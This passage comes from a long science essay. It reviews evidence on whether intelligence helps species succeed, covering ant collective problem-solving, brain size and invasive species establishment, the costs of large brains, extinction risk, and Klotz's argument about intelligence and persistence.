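The best evidence that a colony can solve problems comes from ants carrying heavy loads. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020) scattered small cubes over a board and let longhorn crazy ants drag a ring through them towards the nest. A single ant could slip between the cubes, but the ring often got stuck. The ants got it through mazes with up to 55% of the board blocked, which is close to the limit, because most mazes have no way through above about 60%. They also did far better than a simulated ring that rolled towards the nest with random jolts.

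Much of their advantage came from ants that were not carrying anything. When the ring was stuck, these ants spread out up to about ten centimetres around it. One that found a way past the obstacle could grab the ring and briefly steer it in a new direction. This steering got the ring out of dead ends, while the carriers' shared motion got it around small obstacles.

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, had human volunteers and the same kind of ant solve one puzzle, which was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move is wrong. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone or in groups of about 7 or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of 6 to 9 or 26,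 with the maze scaled to match. The ants took part because the load smelled of food.

Ants in this puzzle can communicate only by pulling. To make the comparison fairer, the team let some human groups talk freely but told others not to speak or gesture, and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. The silent groups held the load by handles that measured how hard each person pulled.

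Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the study at length, reports that very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven succeeded roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always succeeded if they had enough tries. Among people, Giancotti reports that about 60% of individuals, 17% of silent groups and 75% of groups that could talk finished in fewer than 13 attempts. On average people did better than ants, though the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

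A simple rule accounts for most of what the ants did. A newly arrived ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a small group, one newcomer can change the load's direction, so the load wanders. A newcomer to a large group has little effect, so the load keeps its direction, slides along a wall and eventually reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence the group's short-term memory, since no single ant remembers where the load was heading.

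The silent people had the opposite problem. Each could understand the puzzle but could not explain a clever move to the others, so they settled on the obvious one. Talking removed most of the disadvantage, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups allowed to talk did only about as well as their average member. The silent condition is a fair comparison with ants but a poor guide to human teamwork, which normally depends on speech.

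An ant colony can solve a problem that its members cannot solve alone, and this can reasonably be called collective intelligence. But it is narrower than flexible problem-solving. The T-shaped load was new to the ants, but Dreyer and colleagues assume that they treated it like any other load and followed the same rule throughout. People changed their approach to suit the puzzle. Only about 1% of ant species carry heavy loads together at all.

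### Do large colonies need smaller brains?

Ant workers might need smaller brains if the colony does much of the thinking collectively, or larger ones if life in a large group involves more signals to interpret. Comparisons of species support both ideas. In some ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains, while in certain fungus-growing ants, species with more complex societies have workers with relatively smaller brains. Coto and Traniello report both patterns in a single ant species that lives in acacia trees, where a brain region involved in learning is larger in foragers from bigger colonies but smaller in the workers that specialise in defence.

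*Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven related species with similar seed diets and habitats to limit the effects of ancestry, diet and habitat. Workers in larger colonies had heavier brains, but only because their bodies were heavier. Colony size was not significantly linked to relative brain size or the brain's energy use.

Body size mattered much more. The brain accounted for 38% of an ant's resting energy use in the species with the smallest workers, but only 6% in the species with the largest. Eleven species are too few to rule out a modest effect of colony size, and these ants don't form the largest colonies. But the evidence so far doesn't establish a general rule that bigger societies need more intelligent workers or can function with less intelligent ones.

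### The spread of the Argentine ant

The Argentine ant has spread from South America to much of the world without becoming more intelligent. In its native range, colonies are between a few metres and several hundred metres across, neighbouring colonies fight, and the species does not dominate the local ants. Where people have introduced it, ants from nests far apart often treat each other as nestmates. Such a network of nests is called a supercolony. *The underdog invader* (Eyer, Espinoza and colleagues, 2019) reports that Argentine ant supercolonies are between 1 and 6,000 kilometres long.

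Ants recognise nestmates by waxy chemicals on their bodies. A young worker learns her colony's scent and later attacks ants that smell too different. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* (van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui, 2022) tested whether a shared diet in the new countries could have made the ants' scents alike. The researchers fed ants at 32 sites in California one of four foods for four weeks. Ants from the same supercolony stayed peaceful whatever they ate, and ants from different supercolonies kept fighting. In the laboratory, one diet did reduce aggression between supercolonies, but fights remained common. The ants more likely inherited their similar scents, because introduced populations are genetically much more alike than native ones.

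Peace between nests lets Argentine ants put more workers and food into growth and compete with native species in large numbers. van Wilgenburg and colleagues report that native ants and other arthropods commonly decline sharply as a result. Each nest also has many queens, so the death of one matters little. A queen can leave on foot with some of the workers and start a new nest nearby, which is protected from the start.

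At 300 metres a year, which is fast for ants that spread on foot, covering 6,000 kilometres would take 20,000 years. Argentine ants spread that far in little more than a century because people carried them in soil, plants and other cargo. The ants' own traits then allowed small stowaway groups to grow.

Other invasive ants have also formed supercolonies. Eyer and colleagues describe one of big-headed ants up to 3,000 kilometres long in Australia, and one of tawny crazy ants more than 2,000 kilometres long in the southern United States. But most of the more than 200 ant species that have reached new regions stay in disturbed places and do little harm. Ants can also spread widely without forming a supercolony. The dark rover ant has spread from Georgia to California, yet Eyer and colleagues tested DNA from ants in 50 Texas nests and found that nearly every nest was a separate colony, most with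 a single queen. The species' young queens fly, so they can found new nests far from the old one.

Argentine ants do not always win, either. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* reports that a common European ant lost fewer than 5% of its workers in encounters with Argentine ants.

### Whether this counts as intelligence

Ants and termites show that a group can spread widely, become numerous and greatly affect other species without intelligent individuals. Collective intelligence explains some of their success, since trails and shared decisions help colonies find food and nests. But light armour, gut microbes, many queens and inherited scents seem to account for at least as much, and none of these is a form of problem-solving. The clearest case is the Argentine ant, whose relations with neighbouring nests and means of transport changed completely on the way to California,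 while its way of making decisions presumably changed little.

Control over other species is harder to judge. The fungus in a leafcutter nest depends on the ants about as much as cattle depend on farmers. But the colony cannot decide to give up its fungus and hunt instead, the way a farmer can switch from cattle to wheat after a bad year. Argentine ants can wipe out the native ants in an area, but they cannot choose to spare some. People can make such choices, though this does not always give them control. They can inspect cargo to keep Argentine ants out of a new country, but they have rarely managed to remove a large supercolony once it has settled.

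## Are successful invasive species more intelligent?

People carried Argentine ants across the oceans, and they have moved thousands of other species too, some on purpose and some by accident. Many of these introductions fail. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* reports that 744 of 1,466 recorded bird introductions failed, or 51%. Comparing the species that survived with those that died out is the nearest thing biologists have to an experiment on whether intelligence brings success. Introduced species face food, predators and weather they did not evolve with, and flexible problem-solving should help most in those conditions.

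These introductions are a messy experiment because nobody assigned species to places at random. People released animals they wanted to hunt, farm or look at, wherever it suited them. If they happened to release large-brained species in the places that are easiest to invade, large brains would seem to help even if the species succeeded because of the places. Some species also appear in the records many times, and fifty releases of one kind of deer are not fifty independent results. The better studies correct for both problems.

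### Transport, establishment and spread

To become invasive, a species has to travel with people and get loose, then establish a self-sustaining population, and then spread. Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting (2020), in *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?*, describe these stages as a series of filters, any of which can stop a species.

A trait may help an animal at one stage of an invasion and harm it at another. Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, suggest that a bold animal is more likely to climb into a shipment of goods, but that inspectors may be more likely to find it. Intelligence can also help a species reach new places without helping it survive there. People buy parrots partly because the birds are clever, and some escape.

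Nearly all the research on brains concerns establishment. Spread seems to depend on simpler things. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades their descendants had invaded the continent. The ecologist J. G. Skellam took the square root of the area they occupied, plotted it against time and got a straight line, so the edge of their range was advancing at a steady speed. In the standard model of such an advance,

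speed = 2 × √(r × D)

where r is the growth rate of a small population and D measures how quickly individuals scatter. Quadrupling the growth rate doubles the speed. Intelligence can affect the result only by helping animals survive, breed or travel.

### Birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians

In 2005 the biologist Daniel Sol and four others analysed more than 600 introductions of birds around the world. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. So were innovative species, which birdwatchers had often seen feeding in new ways.

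Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, repeated the test on 66 species of mammals, for which 343 of 446 introductions had succeeded. They compared each species' brain size with the size expected for its body size within its own order, such as rodents or carnivores. Their model also accounted for related species having similar results and for some regions being easier to invade. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to succeed. The p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if brain size made no difference, was 0.005.

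In the final model, a brain 50% larger than expected multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 if the team used base-10 logarithms, or about 2.2 if it used natural logarithms. That would raise a species' chances from the average of 77% to about 82% or 88%, respectively. A larger brain helps, but mammals with ordinary brains usually succeed too.

A small group of newcomers can die out because its members fail to find food or avoid enemies, so that deaths outnumber births. Even if births outnumber deaths on average, a run of bad luck can wipe out so small a group. Sol and colleagues suggest that large brains reduce both risks, since an animal that copes better with novelty finds more food and is less likely to die young.

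In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) studied 561 introductions of 72 species of reptiles and amphibians. Species with larger brains relative to body size succeeded more often in six of seven regions and less often in Australasia, but the positive link was clear in only three of the six. In the other three (Oceania, tropical Asia and sub-Saharan Africa), the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Tropical Asia had only one failed introduction on record and sub-Saharan Africa only two. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarce in Australasia, which makes a large brain's energy needs a disadvantage there, but they did not test this.

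They also doubt that the benefit came from intelligence. Reptiles and amphibians lack structures directly comparable to the forebrain of birds and mammals, so a larger brain may instead give them sharper senses or better coordination.

The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the other groups. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review of tests of self-control, calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial". A comparison of 39 carnivore species found that relative brain size predicted success at solving problems. Among primates, however, species with larger absolute brain volume showed better self-control. Sol and colleagues found no link between absolute brain mass and establishment in mammals. If absolute size is the better guide to intelligence, the link they found with relative brain size is weak evidence that intelligence helps mammals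 establish.

### Studies that found no benefit

The pattern may not extend to fish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species found no effect of relative brain size. With only 17 species, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

Relative brain size also did not predict which parrots would establish themselves in the United States. Birdwatchers have seen 73 introduced species there, and about a third of them breed. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, Dickinson, Young and colleagues (2023) used phylogenetic regression and found no significant effect of relative brain size (p = 0.34) or body mass (p = 0.38). Only the time since the species was first seen in the country had a clear effect (p = 0.002).

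This is a weak test, and Dickinson and colleagues themselves call the model cursory, since it leaves out the number of founders and the local temperature. All parrots have large brains for birds, so there is little contrast between species. The team also counted a species as established only if it had at least 25 sightings, which favours species that have been around longer. Still, cockatoos did badly in the United States, although one cockatoo species is known for inventing tools.

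Few studies test learning directly instead of using brains as a stand-in for intelligence. Szabo and colleagues found only 17 studies that compared species, and six of those relied on brain size or another proxy.

Bezzina and colleagues tested two small lizards that live side by side in the suburbs of Sydney. The delicate skink has invaded Hawaii and New Zealand, while the garden skink has not established itself abroad, though inspectors have caught both species in goods entering New Zealand. Sixteen lizards of each species had 15 tries at a Y-shaped maze, with a cricket always in the same arm. Both species got faster, and the garden skink was faster throughout, but neither became more likely to turn the right way. Instead, the lizards spent less time frozen as the trials went on, and the delicate skink froze more. Since neither species learned where the food was, the experiment can't show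 which learns better.

Some invasive invertebrates learned faster or remembered longer than native species. Szabo and colleagues describe an experiment in which invasive green crabs learned to find a buried mussel faster than blue crabs native to North America, though both species remembered the location equally well ten days later. In another experiment, after two hours of exposure to a predator's smell, an invasive crayfish reacted to the smell for four weeks, while a native crayfish did so for only one. When the exposure lasted a day, the native crayfish also remembered the smell for four weeks.

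Such comparisons are flawed because the native species is not a failed invader. Blue crabs, the native species in the mussel experiment, have themselves invaded the Mediterranean, so the experiment compares two successful invaders. Fruit flies allow a cleaner comparison, between a population that moved and one of the same species that stayed. Female flies from Chile, where the species arrived in the 1970s, were no better than European females at learning where to lay their eggs, but they laid more eggs.

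### Birds in cities and on islands

Birds also move into new places without human help. Carrete and Tella (2011), in *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size*, studied which species had entered a young South American city. Species with relatively larger brains had done better. They also measured how close a car could come before a bird in the countryside fled. Once they accounted for how much this distance varied within each species, brain size explained nothing further. A species whose members differ widely in fear includes a few unusually tame birds, and these seem to be the ones that settle in town. Brains may still matter indirectly, because species with larger brains also varied more in their fear, but Carrete and Tella had data on both brain size and fear for only 21 species.

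*Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* finds a general advantage for larger brains across 629 species in 27 cities. Small-brained birds can do just as well if they spread their breeding over many attempts, so that losing one brood matters little. Birds also seem to have more than one way to survive in harsh climates. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that large-brained birds are unusually common in cold, unpredictable conditions, yet grouse, which have small brains, live in such places all year.

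Birds found only on oceanic islands have larger brains for their size than other birds, but this difference seems to have evolved after they colonised the islands. Sayol, Downing and colleagues (2018), in *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, compared 110 of these species with 1,821 others. Large-brained families were no more likely to have species on islands, and reconstructed ancestors that colonised islands had no larger brains than those that stayed on the mainland. Island life may have favoured larger brains because food supplies vary more from year to year and the birds can't easily leave. The evidence that brains grew after arrival is moderate, since the estimated range for the increase just includes zero.

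Not every island animal has a relatively smaller brain than its mainland relatives. Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022), in *How to behave when marooned*, call the evidence on island cognition very mixed, and list extinct dwarf hippos on Madagascar whose brains were small even for their reduced bodies. But Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025), in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox (Urocyon littoralis)*, found that the fox of California's Channel Islands, which people probably brought to some of the islands, has a relatively larger brain than the mainland grey fox.

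The findings on island birds are consistent with the studies of released birds. People transported the released birds, but a bird that reaches an island unaided has to fly or drift across the sea. Strong wings or a habit of wandering may matter more for that crossing than problem-solving.

### Rival explanations

The number of animals released is the best-supported alternative to intelligence, and in the mammal study the evidence for it was stronger than the evidence for brain size. Suppose each founder has a chance p of leaving lasting descendants, independently of the others. Then the chance that a release of n animals succeeds is

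1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, five founders have a 23% chance of success and fifty have a 92% chance. Real releases of a few animals often do worse than this, because the survivors may never find a mate. The muskrats near Prague bred quickly, but they were also lucky. Numbers can't fully explain the benefit of brains, though, because Sol and colleagues allowed for the number of animals released, and Amiel and colleagues for the number of separate introductions.

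A familiar climate should also help, but it is harder to measure. Sol and colleagues found no advantage for mammals released within their own biogeographical region, but this is a crude test because one region can contain both desert and rainforest. *Big-brained alien birds tend to occur climatic niche shifts through enhanced behavioral innovation*, a more recent study, compared the climates that 117 introduced bird species occupy at home and abroad. More than three quarters had expanded into climates they do not occupy at home. Brain size affected this shift only indirectly, because larger-brained birds innovate more. New techniques for getting food mattered more than a willingness to eat new foods. All 117 species were successful invaders, though, so we can't learn from this study how many others failed because the climate was wrong.

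The evidence that fast breeding helps a species establish itself is surprisingly poor, although biologists commonly expect fast breeders to make good invaders. *Personality, predation and group size*, a study of invasive lionfish, lists high fecundity, a broad diet and tolerance of varied conditions among the widely recognised advantages. But in the mammal study, the number of young per year made no significant difference to establishment, and the fish that laid more eggs did worse. A fast breeder gets through the dangerous early period sooner, but a long-lived animal can survive a bad year and breed in the next, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

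Breadth of diet and habitat is difficult to separate from intelligence. Mammals that use more kinds of habitat established themselves somewhat more often, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). Sayol and colleagues cite research showing that generalist birds tend to have larger brains. An animal may have a broad diet because it is good at working out how to eat different foods, or simply because it can digest many of them.

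Wild pigs have nearly all of these advantages. They are intelligent, eat almost anything and have three to eight piglets in an average litter, and hunters keep releasing them in new places. In *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density*, Lewis, Farnsworth and colleagues (2017) gathered 129 estimates of wild pig density from five continents. Climate, plant cover, farmland and the number of large predator species together explained 55% of the variation in density on the mainland. Density averaged 18.5 pigs per square kilometre on islands and 2.75 on the mainland. Island pigs are presumably no more intelligent than mainland pigs, so this nearly sevenfold difference must have other causes.

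### Invaders without brains

Studies of brain size leave out the many invaders that have no brain. More than 13,000 plant species have established themselves outside their native range. According to *Plant invasion and naturalization are influenced by genome size, ecology and economic use globally*, the successful ones tend to have large native ranges, produce many seeds and grow fast. They also tend to be useful to people, who plant them repeatedly.

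The zebra mussel has a few clusters of nerve cells instead of a brain. It is native to the Black and Caspian Sea region and reached the North American Great Lakes in the 1980s in ships' ballast water. A female can release hundreds of thousands of eggs in a year, and the larvae drift with the current. The mussels now clog water pipes and filter out much of the plankton that other animals eat. Chestnut blight, a fungus from Asia, has no nerve cells. It killed billions of American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century because the trees had little resistance to it.

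Among land vertebrates, a larger brain seems to improve the odds of establishment somewhat, which supports the modest claim that intelligence helps among otherwise similar animals. Across life as a whole, invaders don't need a brain, and the number of arrivals and the conditions they meet matter more. A species can also establish itself without gaining control over the species around it, as the muskrats did.

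## Why have other intelligent animals stayed rare?

A larger brain seems to help land vertebrates settle in a new country, but intelligent animals are not always numerous. Some crows are, but every species of great ape apart from humans is endangered. No other intelligent animal has much control over the species around it, and this needs a separate explanation from low numbers. Slow breeding can explain why there are few orangutans, but not why intelligent animals in general lack control, since a common octopus can lay more than 100,000 eggs and has no more control over other species than an orangutan.

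### Six kinds of intelligent animal

Great apes can solve physical problems that are new to them. In one experiment, researchers left a peanut floating in a tube, too far down to reach. All five orangutans collected water in their mouths and spat it into the tube until the peanut rose. Only about 100,000 orangutans remain on Borneo and fewer than 15,000 on Sumatra, because people have cleared their forests and killed many of them. A female has her first baby at about 15 and then one every seven or eight years, so a population takes decades to recover. Apes have hands, and wild chimpanzees use them to crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with stems. Young chimpanzees learn these skills from their elders, but the techniques seem to improve little from one generation to the next. This lack of progress may be the main reason chimpanzees have gained no control over other species.

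Elephants can coordinate with a partner. In a test in Thailand, two elephants had to pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring in a tray of food. If one pulled alone, it only dragged the rope away from the other. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner. Africa has a little over 400,000 elephants, down from several million about a century ago, and Asia has about 50,000. People have killed them for ivory and taken over their land. Pregnancy lasts 22 months and usually produces one calf, so elephants replace their losses slowly. A trunk can pick up a peanut or uproot a tree, but having only one makes it hard for an elephant to hold an object and work on it at the same time.

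Bottlenose dolphins are not rare, with at least several hundred thousand living in warm and temperate seas around the world. Researchers in Hawaii taught a dolphin a language of gestures in which word order mattered, and she could distinguish "take the hoop to the ball" from "take the ball to the hoop." Flippers and life in water probably keep dolphins from becoming ecologically dominant. Some Australian dolphins protect their snouts with sponges while searching the sea floor, but a dolphin can't tie a knot or light a fire, and without fire it can't cook food or work metal.

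Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023) note in *Why birds are smart* that crows and parrots have abilities comparable with those of chimpanzees, though the birds' brains weigh only 1 to 25 grams and chimpanzees' brains weigh about 400 grams. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a similar match between ravens and apes. Ravens live across most of the northern hemisphere, and North America has tens of millions of American crows, which eat almost anything and do well around people.

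Other crows have much smaller ranges. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* counts 10 tool-using species among the 40 in the crow genus, and the most famous of them is native only to New Caledonia. The Hawaiian crow, which also probes for food with sticks, died out in the wild in 2002 and survives mainly in captivity. Species in the genus have similar relative brain sizes, so brain size can't explain why some are abundant and others live on a single group of islands. Even the abundant species can handle objects only with their beaks and feet, and they have to stay light enough to fly.

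Grey parrots can infer where food is. If a researcher shakes one of two boxes and it makes no sound, the parrot chooses the other. The species is endangered, and Ghana has lost more than 90% of its grey parrots since the early 1990s, largely to the pet trade and logging. Large parrots tend to mature late and raise few chicks. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that longer-lived parrots are more likely to be threatened.

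Octopuses can use their eyes to guide an arm. In one test, six of seven octopuses learned to steer an arm through a clear maze to food they could see. Part of the route was above water, so the arm couldn't just follow a scent. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species in shallow water or on the sea floor had larger brains, but more social species did not. Nobody knows how many octopuses there are, but fishers catch hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, so octopuses as a group are not rare. Most live alone for a year or two and breed once. The mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so each generation has to learn almost everything for itself.

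Humans have caused much of the rarity of apes, elephants and grey parrots, so their present numbers are weak evidence about whether intelligence helped them against competitors other than humans. But even when elephants numbered in the millions, they did not control the animals around them.

### What a large brain costs

Brain tissue needs a large and constant supply of energy. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20–25% of an adult's energy at rest. In a young animal, the share can exceed half. Body fat is a poor backup because it can meet only 60–70% of the brain's energy needs. Hibernating mammals, which eat little or nothing for months, have smaller brains than related species that don't hibernate.

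An animal can fuel a larger brain by eating more or by using less energy for something else, such as reproduction. Larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, grow more slowly, and breed later and less often. Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from comparing species, but *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) also cites an experiment in which researchers bred some lines of guppies for large brains and others for small ones. The large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring.

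Large-brained offspring often need a lot from their parents. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, found that vertebrates with larger brains tend to have warmer bodies and larger newborns. The link with newborn size appeared only where parents protect or feed their eggs or embryos, and parents who put that much into each offspring can't have many.

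*Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) reports that a primate species with a relative brain size one standard deviation above average (larger than in about five species out of six) typically starts breeding 0.6 standard deviations later than average and has a birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower. Its maximum lifespan is typically only 0.2 standard deviations longer, which probably doesn't make up for the lost births.

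A population lasts only if each female leaves, on average, at least one daughter who survives to breed. Suppose an orangutan has her first baby at 15 and another every seven and a half years until she is 45. That makes five births, or 2.5 daughters on average:

surviving daughters = 2.5 × share of daughters who live to breed

The population shrinks unless at least 40% of daughters survive. If hunters usually kill females shortly before age 30, each female has only two births, or one daughter on average, so every daughter has to survive to keep the population from shrinking.

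Humans have larger brains than other great apes but breed faster. Heldstab and colleagues attribute this faster breeding to help from fathers and other group members, which reduces the burden on mothers.

### Do large brains keep animals alive?

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, flexible behaviour lowers mortality, for example by letting an animal switch to other food in a bad season. A large-brained species could then survive despite breeding slowly, because its members live longer.

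Song and van Schaik tested part of this idea on 18 species of wild primate, using long-term records of how many females survived from birth to first breeding. Species with larger relative brains had better survival, even though slow development should lower it by keeping the young at risk for more years. When relative brain size was one standard deviation higher, the survival measure was 0.77 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.47 for body mass. The benefit was already present in the first year, when infants can do little for themselves, so it probably comes from better care by adults. The sample is small, though, and slow-breeding mothers may take better care of each infant whatever the size of their brains.

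The evidence from parrots covers many more species. Smeele and colleagues used zoo records to estimate life expectancy for 217 parrot species. Those with larger relative brains lived longer, and the link weakened only slightly when the team allowed for development time and the number of eggs. This is evidence against the idea that large brains lengthen life only by slowing growth. But zoo parrots are cared for by keepers and protected from predators, so the study can't show that intelligence keeps parrots alive in the wild.

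It is also unclear which abilities come with a larger brain. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* describes tests on 203 birds of 15 species. Larger-brained species were better at getting hard-to-reach food, but no better at learning which cue led to a reward or at controlling themselves.

### Brain size, extinction and range

Longer lives for individuals don't guarantee that their species survives. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 living mammal species, scoring each from 0 (least concern) to 4 (critically endangered) according to the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They used phylogenetic path analysis, which combines several phylogenetic regressions to test whether one trait is linked to another directly or through something in between. The best models contained this chain:

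larger brain → longer pregnancy and later weaning → higher extinction risk

After the team accounted for slow breeding and population density, brain size had no clear effect of its own on risk, except in primates, where larger brains still went with higher risk. Slow breeding was clearly linked to risk among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. The team found no clear link among 40 species that face habitat loss without exploitation, but only 11 of those were threatened, so the team could easily have missed one. Stanford reports that another analysis of living mammals, by Abelson, also found more endangered species among those with large brains for their body size, and that the small-bodied ones fared worst.

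Including extinct species changes the result. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, using the volume inside the skull as a measure of brain size. For a given body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. The gap fell to 53% when the team allowed for differences between orders, such as primates and carnivores, and to 14% in a phylogenetic regression, which accounts for how closely the species are related.

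Much of the 53% gap therefore reflects shared ancestry rather than 50 separate extinctions. Several of the groups with the smallest brains, including giant ground sloths and giant relatives of the wombat, lived mainly in the Americas or Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. That inexperience may have contributed more to their extinction than their small brains did. Body size also predicted extinction better than brain size did, though using both gave better predictions than body size alone.

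*Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studies disagree partly because some leave out extinct species. It covers 210 species that have lived in tropical forests during the past 130,000 years. When the analysis included the 11 globally extinct species, smaller-brained species had a higher extinction risk. Among the remaining species, brain size had no clear association with disappearance from particular regions or forests. If the small-brained species that coped worst with people are already extinct, a study of the survivors can't detect what happened to them. However, 11 extinctions is a small sample, and the paper takes some of its brain measurements from Dembitzer and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

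Long generations also raised extinction risk in the analysis that included extinct species. A large brain may therefore help a species cope with new dangers, while the slow breeding that comes with it makes lost animals harder to replace. Which effect matters more would depend on the danger. An animal might learn to avoid a new predator or find new food, but that helps little if people with guns kill adults faster than the young can grow up. The drawbacks of a large brain may be smaller for birds because mothers often have help feeding the chicks, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite evidence that large-brained birds are not at higher risk of extinction.

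Large brains don't necessarily go with large ranges either. Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen (2022), in *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size*, studied 124 species of land carnivore. Species with larger brains for their body size tended to have smaller geographic ranges, although each individual used a larger area. Together, these two measures explained only 12% of the variation in relative brain size. The team suggests that a large brain helps a carnivore in some environments, but that its energy needs make it harder to colonise others. Alternatively, carnivores may have evolved larger brains after settling in restricted habitats, as Sayol and colleagues concluded for birds on islands.

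According to *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, grouse and other small-brained birds of harsh climates survive the winter by having large bodies and eating food that is hard to digest but easy to find. A bird that can live on such food has less need to work out where to find something better.

### Klotz's argument from persistence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence has a poor record over evolutionary time. Klotz judges success mainly by how long a lineage lasts, because that measure applies equally to organisms with and without minds. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 3 billion years, and horseshoe crabs, at more than 450 million years, have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

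Klotz adds that mass extinctions did not favour intelligent animals. The survivors tended to be small, to have broad diets, or to live in burrows or water, and mammals' brains grew after the dinosaurs died out. Humans have also created new ways to destroy themselves. They took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it, and that even an AGI with the right goals would have the same problem.

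The comparison of ages is between one species, Homo sapiens, and whole lineages, such as horseshoe crabs. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and a mammal species typically lasts about a million. Human ancestors were also alive 450 million years ago, so the human lineage is as old as the horseshoe crab's. Human-like intelligence evolved only recently in that lineage. Even if we count other large-brained humans, such as Neanderthals, there are too few cases to establish how long intelligent species tend to last.

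*Homo sapiens* has not failed yet, either. Suppose a species faces a constant risk of extinction and can expect to last a million years on average. Its chance of surviving the first 300,000 years is

e^(−0.3) ≈ 74%

If intelligence tripled the risk, the chance of surviving this long would be e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Survival would be unremarkable with or without that increase, so the human record is only weak evidence for one possibility over the other. Klotz accepts that the evidence is not conclusive and that looking only at living lineages leaves out those that went extinct. Trilobites, for example, had no general intelligence and died out after about 270 million years.

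The mass extinctions are weak evidence too. No animal with human-like intelligence was alive during any of the five largest, so they can't show how one would fare. Klotz cites as evidence that fossil researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but they could not have found its effect if they did not measure it. Klotz also counts ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, among the behaviourally complex victims because they controlled their buoyancy in complex ways, but that is hardly a sign of intelligence. Dembitzer and colleagues could measure brains in the more recent extinctions they studied, and found that the survivors' brains were somewhat larger.

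Klotz's argument is stronger for self-made dangers, since no other species could build a nuclear weapon. Still, animals can destroy their own populations without much intelligence. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. With no predators, they increased to about 6,000 by 1963 and stripped the island of most of the lichen they needed in winter. Nearly all of them died in the next hard winter. Reindeer elsewhere were unaffected, but a nuclear war or an engineered disease could reach people almost everywhere.

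Whether intelligence helps a species last is also a separate question from whether it brings control, because a species with a short history, and perhaps a short future, can still decide what happens to much older ones. Horseshoe crabs outlasted the dinosaurs, but people now take hundreds of thousands of them from the sea each year to draw their blood, which drug companies use to test medicines for contamination. Along the Atlantic coast of the United States, officials decide how many additional crabs fishers may catch for bait.

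## When did humans become dominant?

The date depends on the measure of dominance. Humans probably had an outsized effect on other large animals by about 50,000 years ago, when at most a few million people were alive. Much later, they began to control how other species live and breed by domesticating dogs, livestock and crops. Humans became dominant by weight among mammals only after the 1850s. Human brains had already reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago.

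Early population figures are rough. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) gives a figure of about 4 million people for 12,000 years ago. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* cites estimates of 5 to 10 million before farming, and *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites a range of 5 to 20 million. The later totals in the table come from Globechart's *World Population History*.

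Geneticists can estimate only the effective population size of the first *Homo sapiens*, which is the number of breeding individuals that would produce the observed genetic diversity in an idealised population. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 15,000 to 18,000. The number of people alive was probably several times larger.

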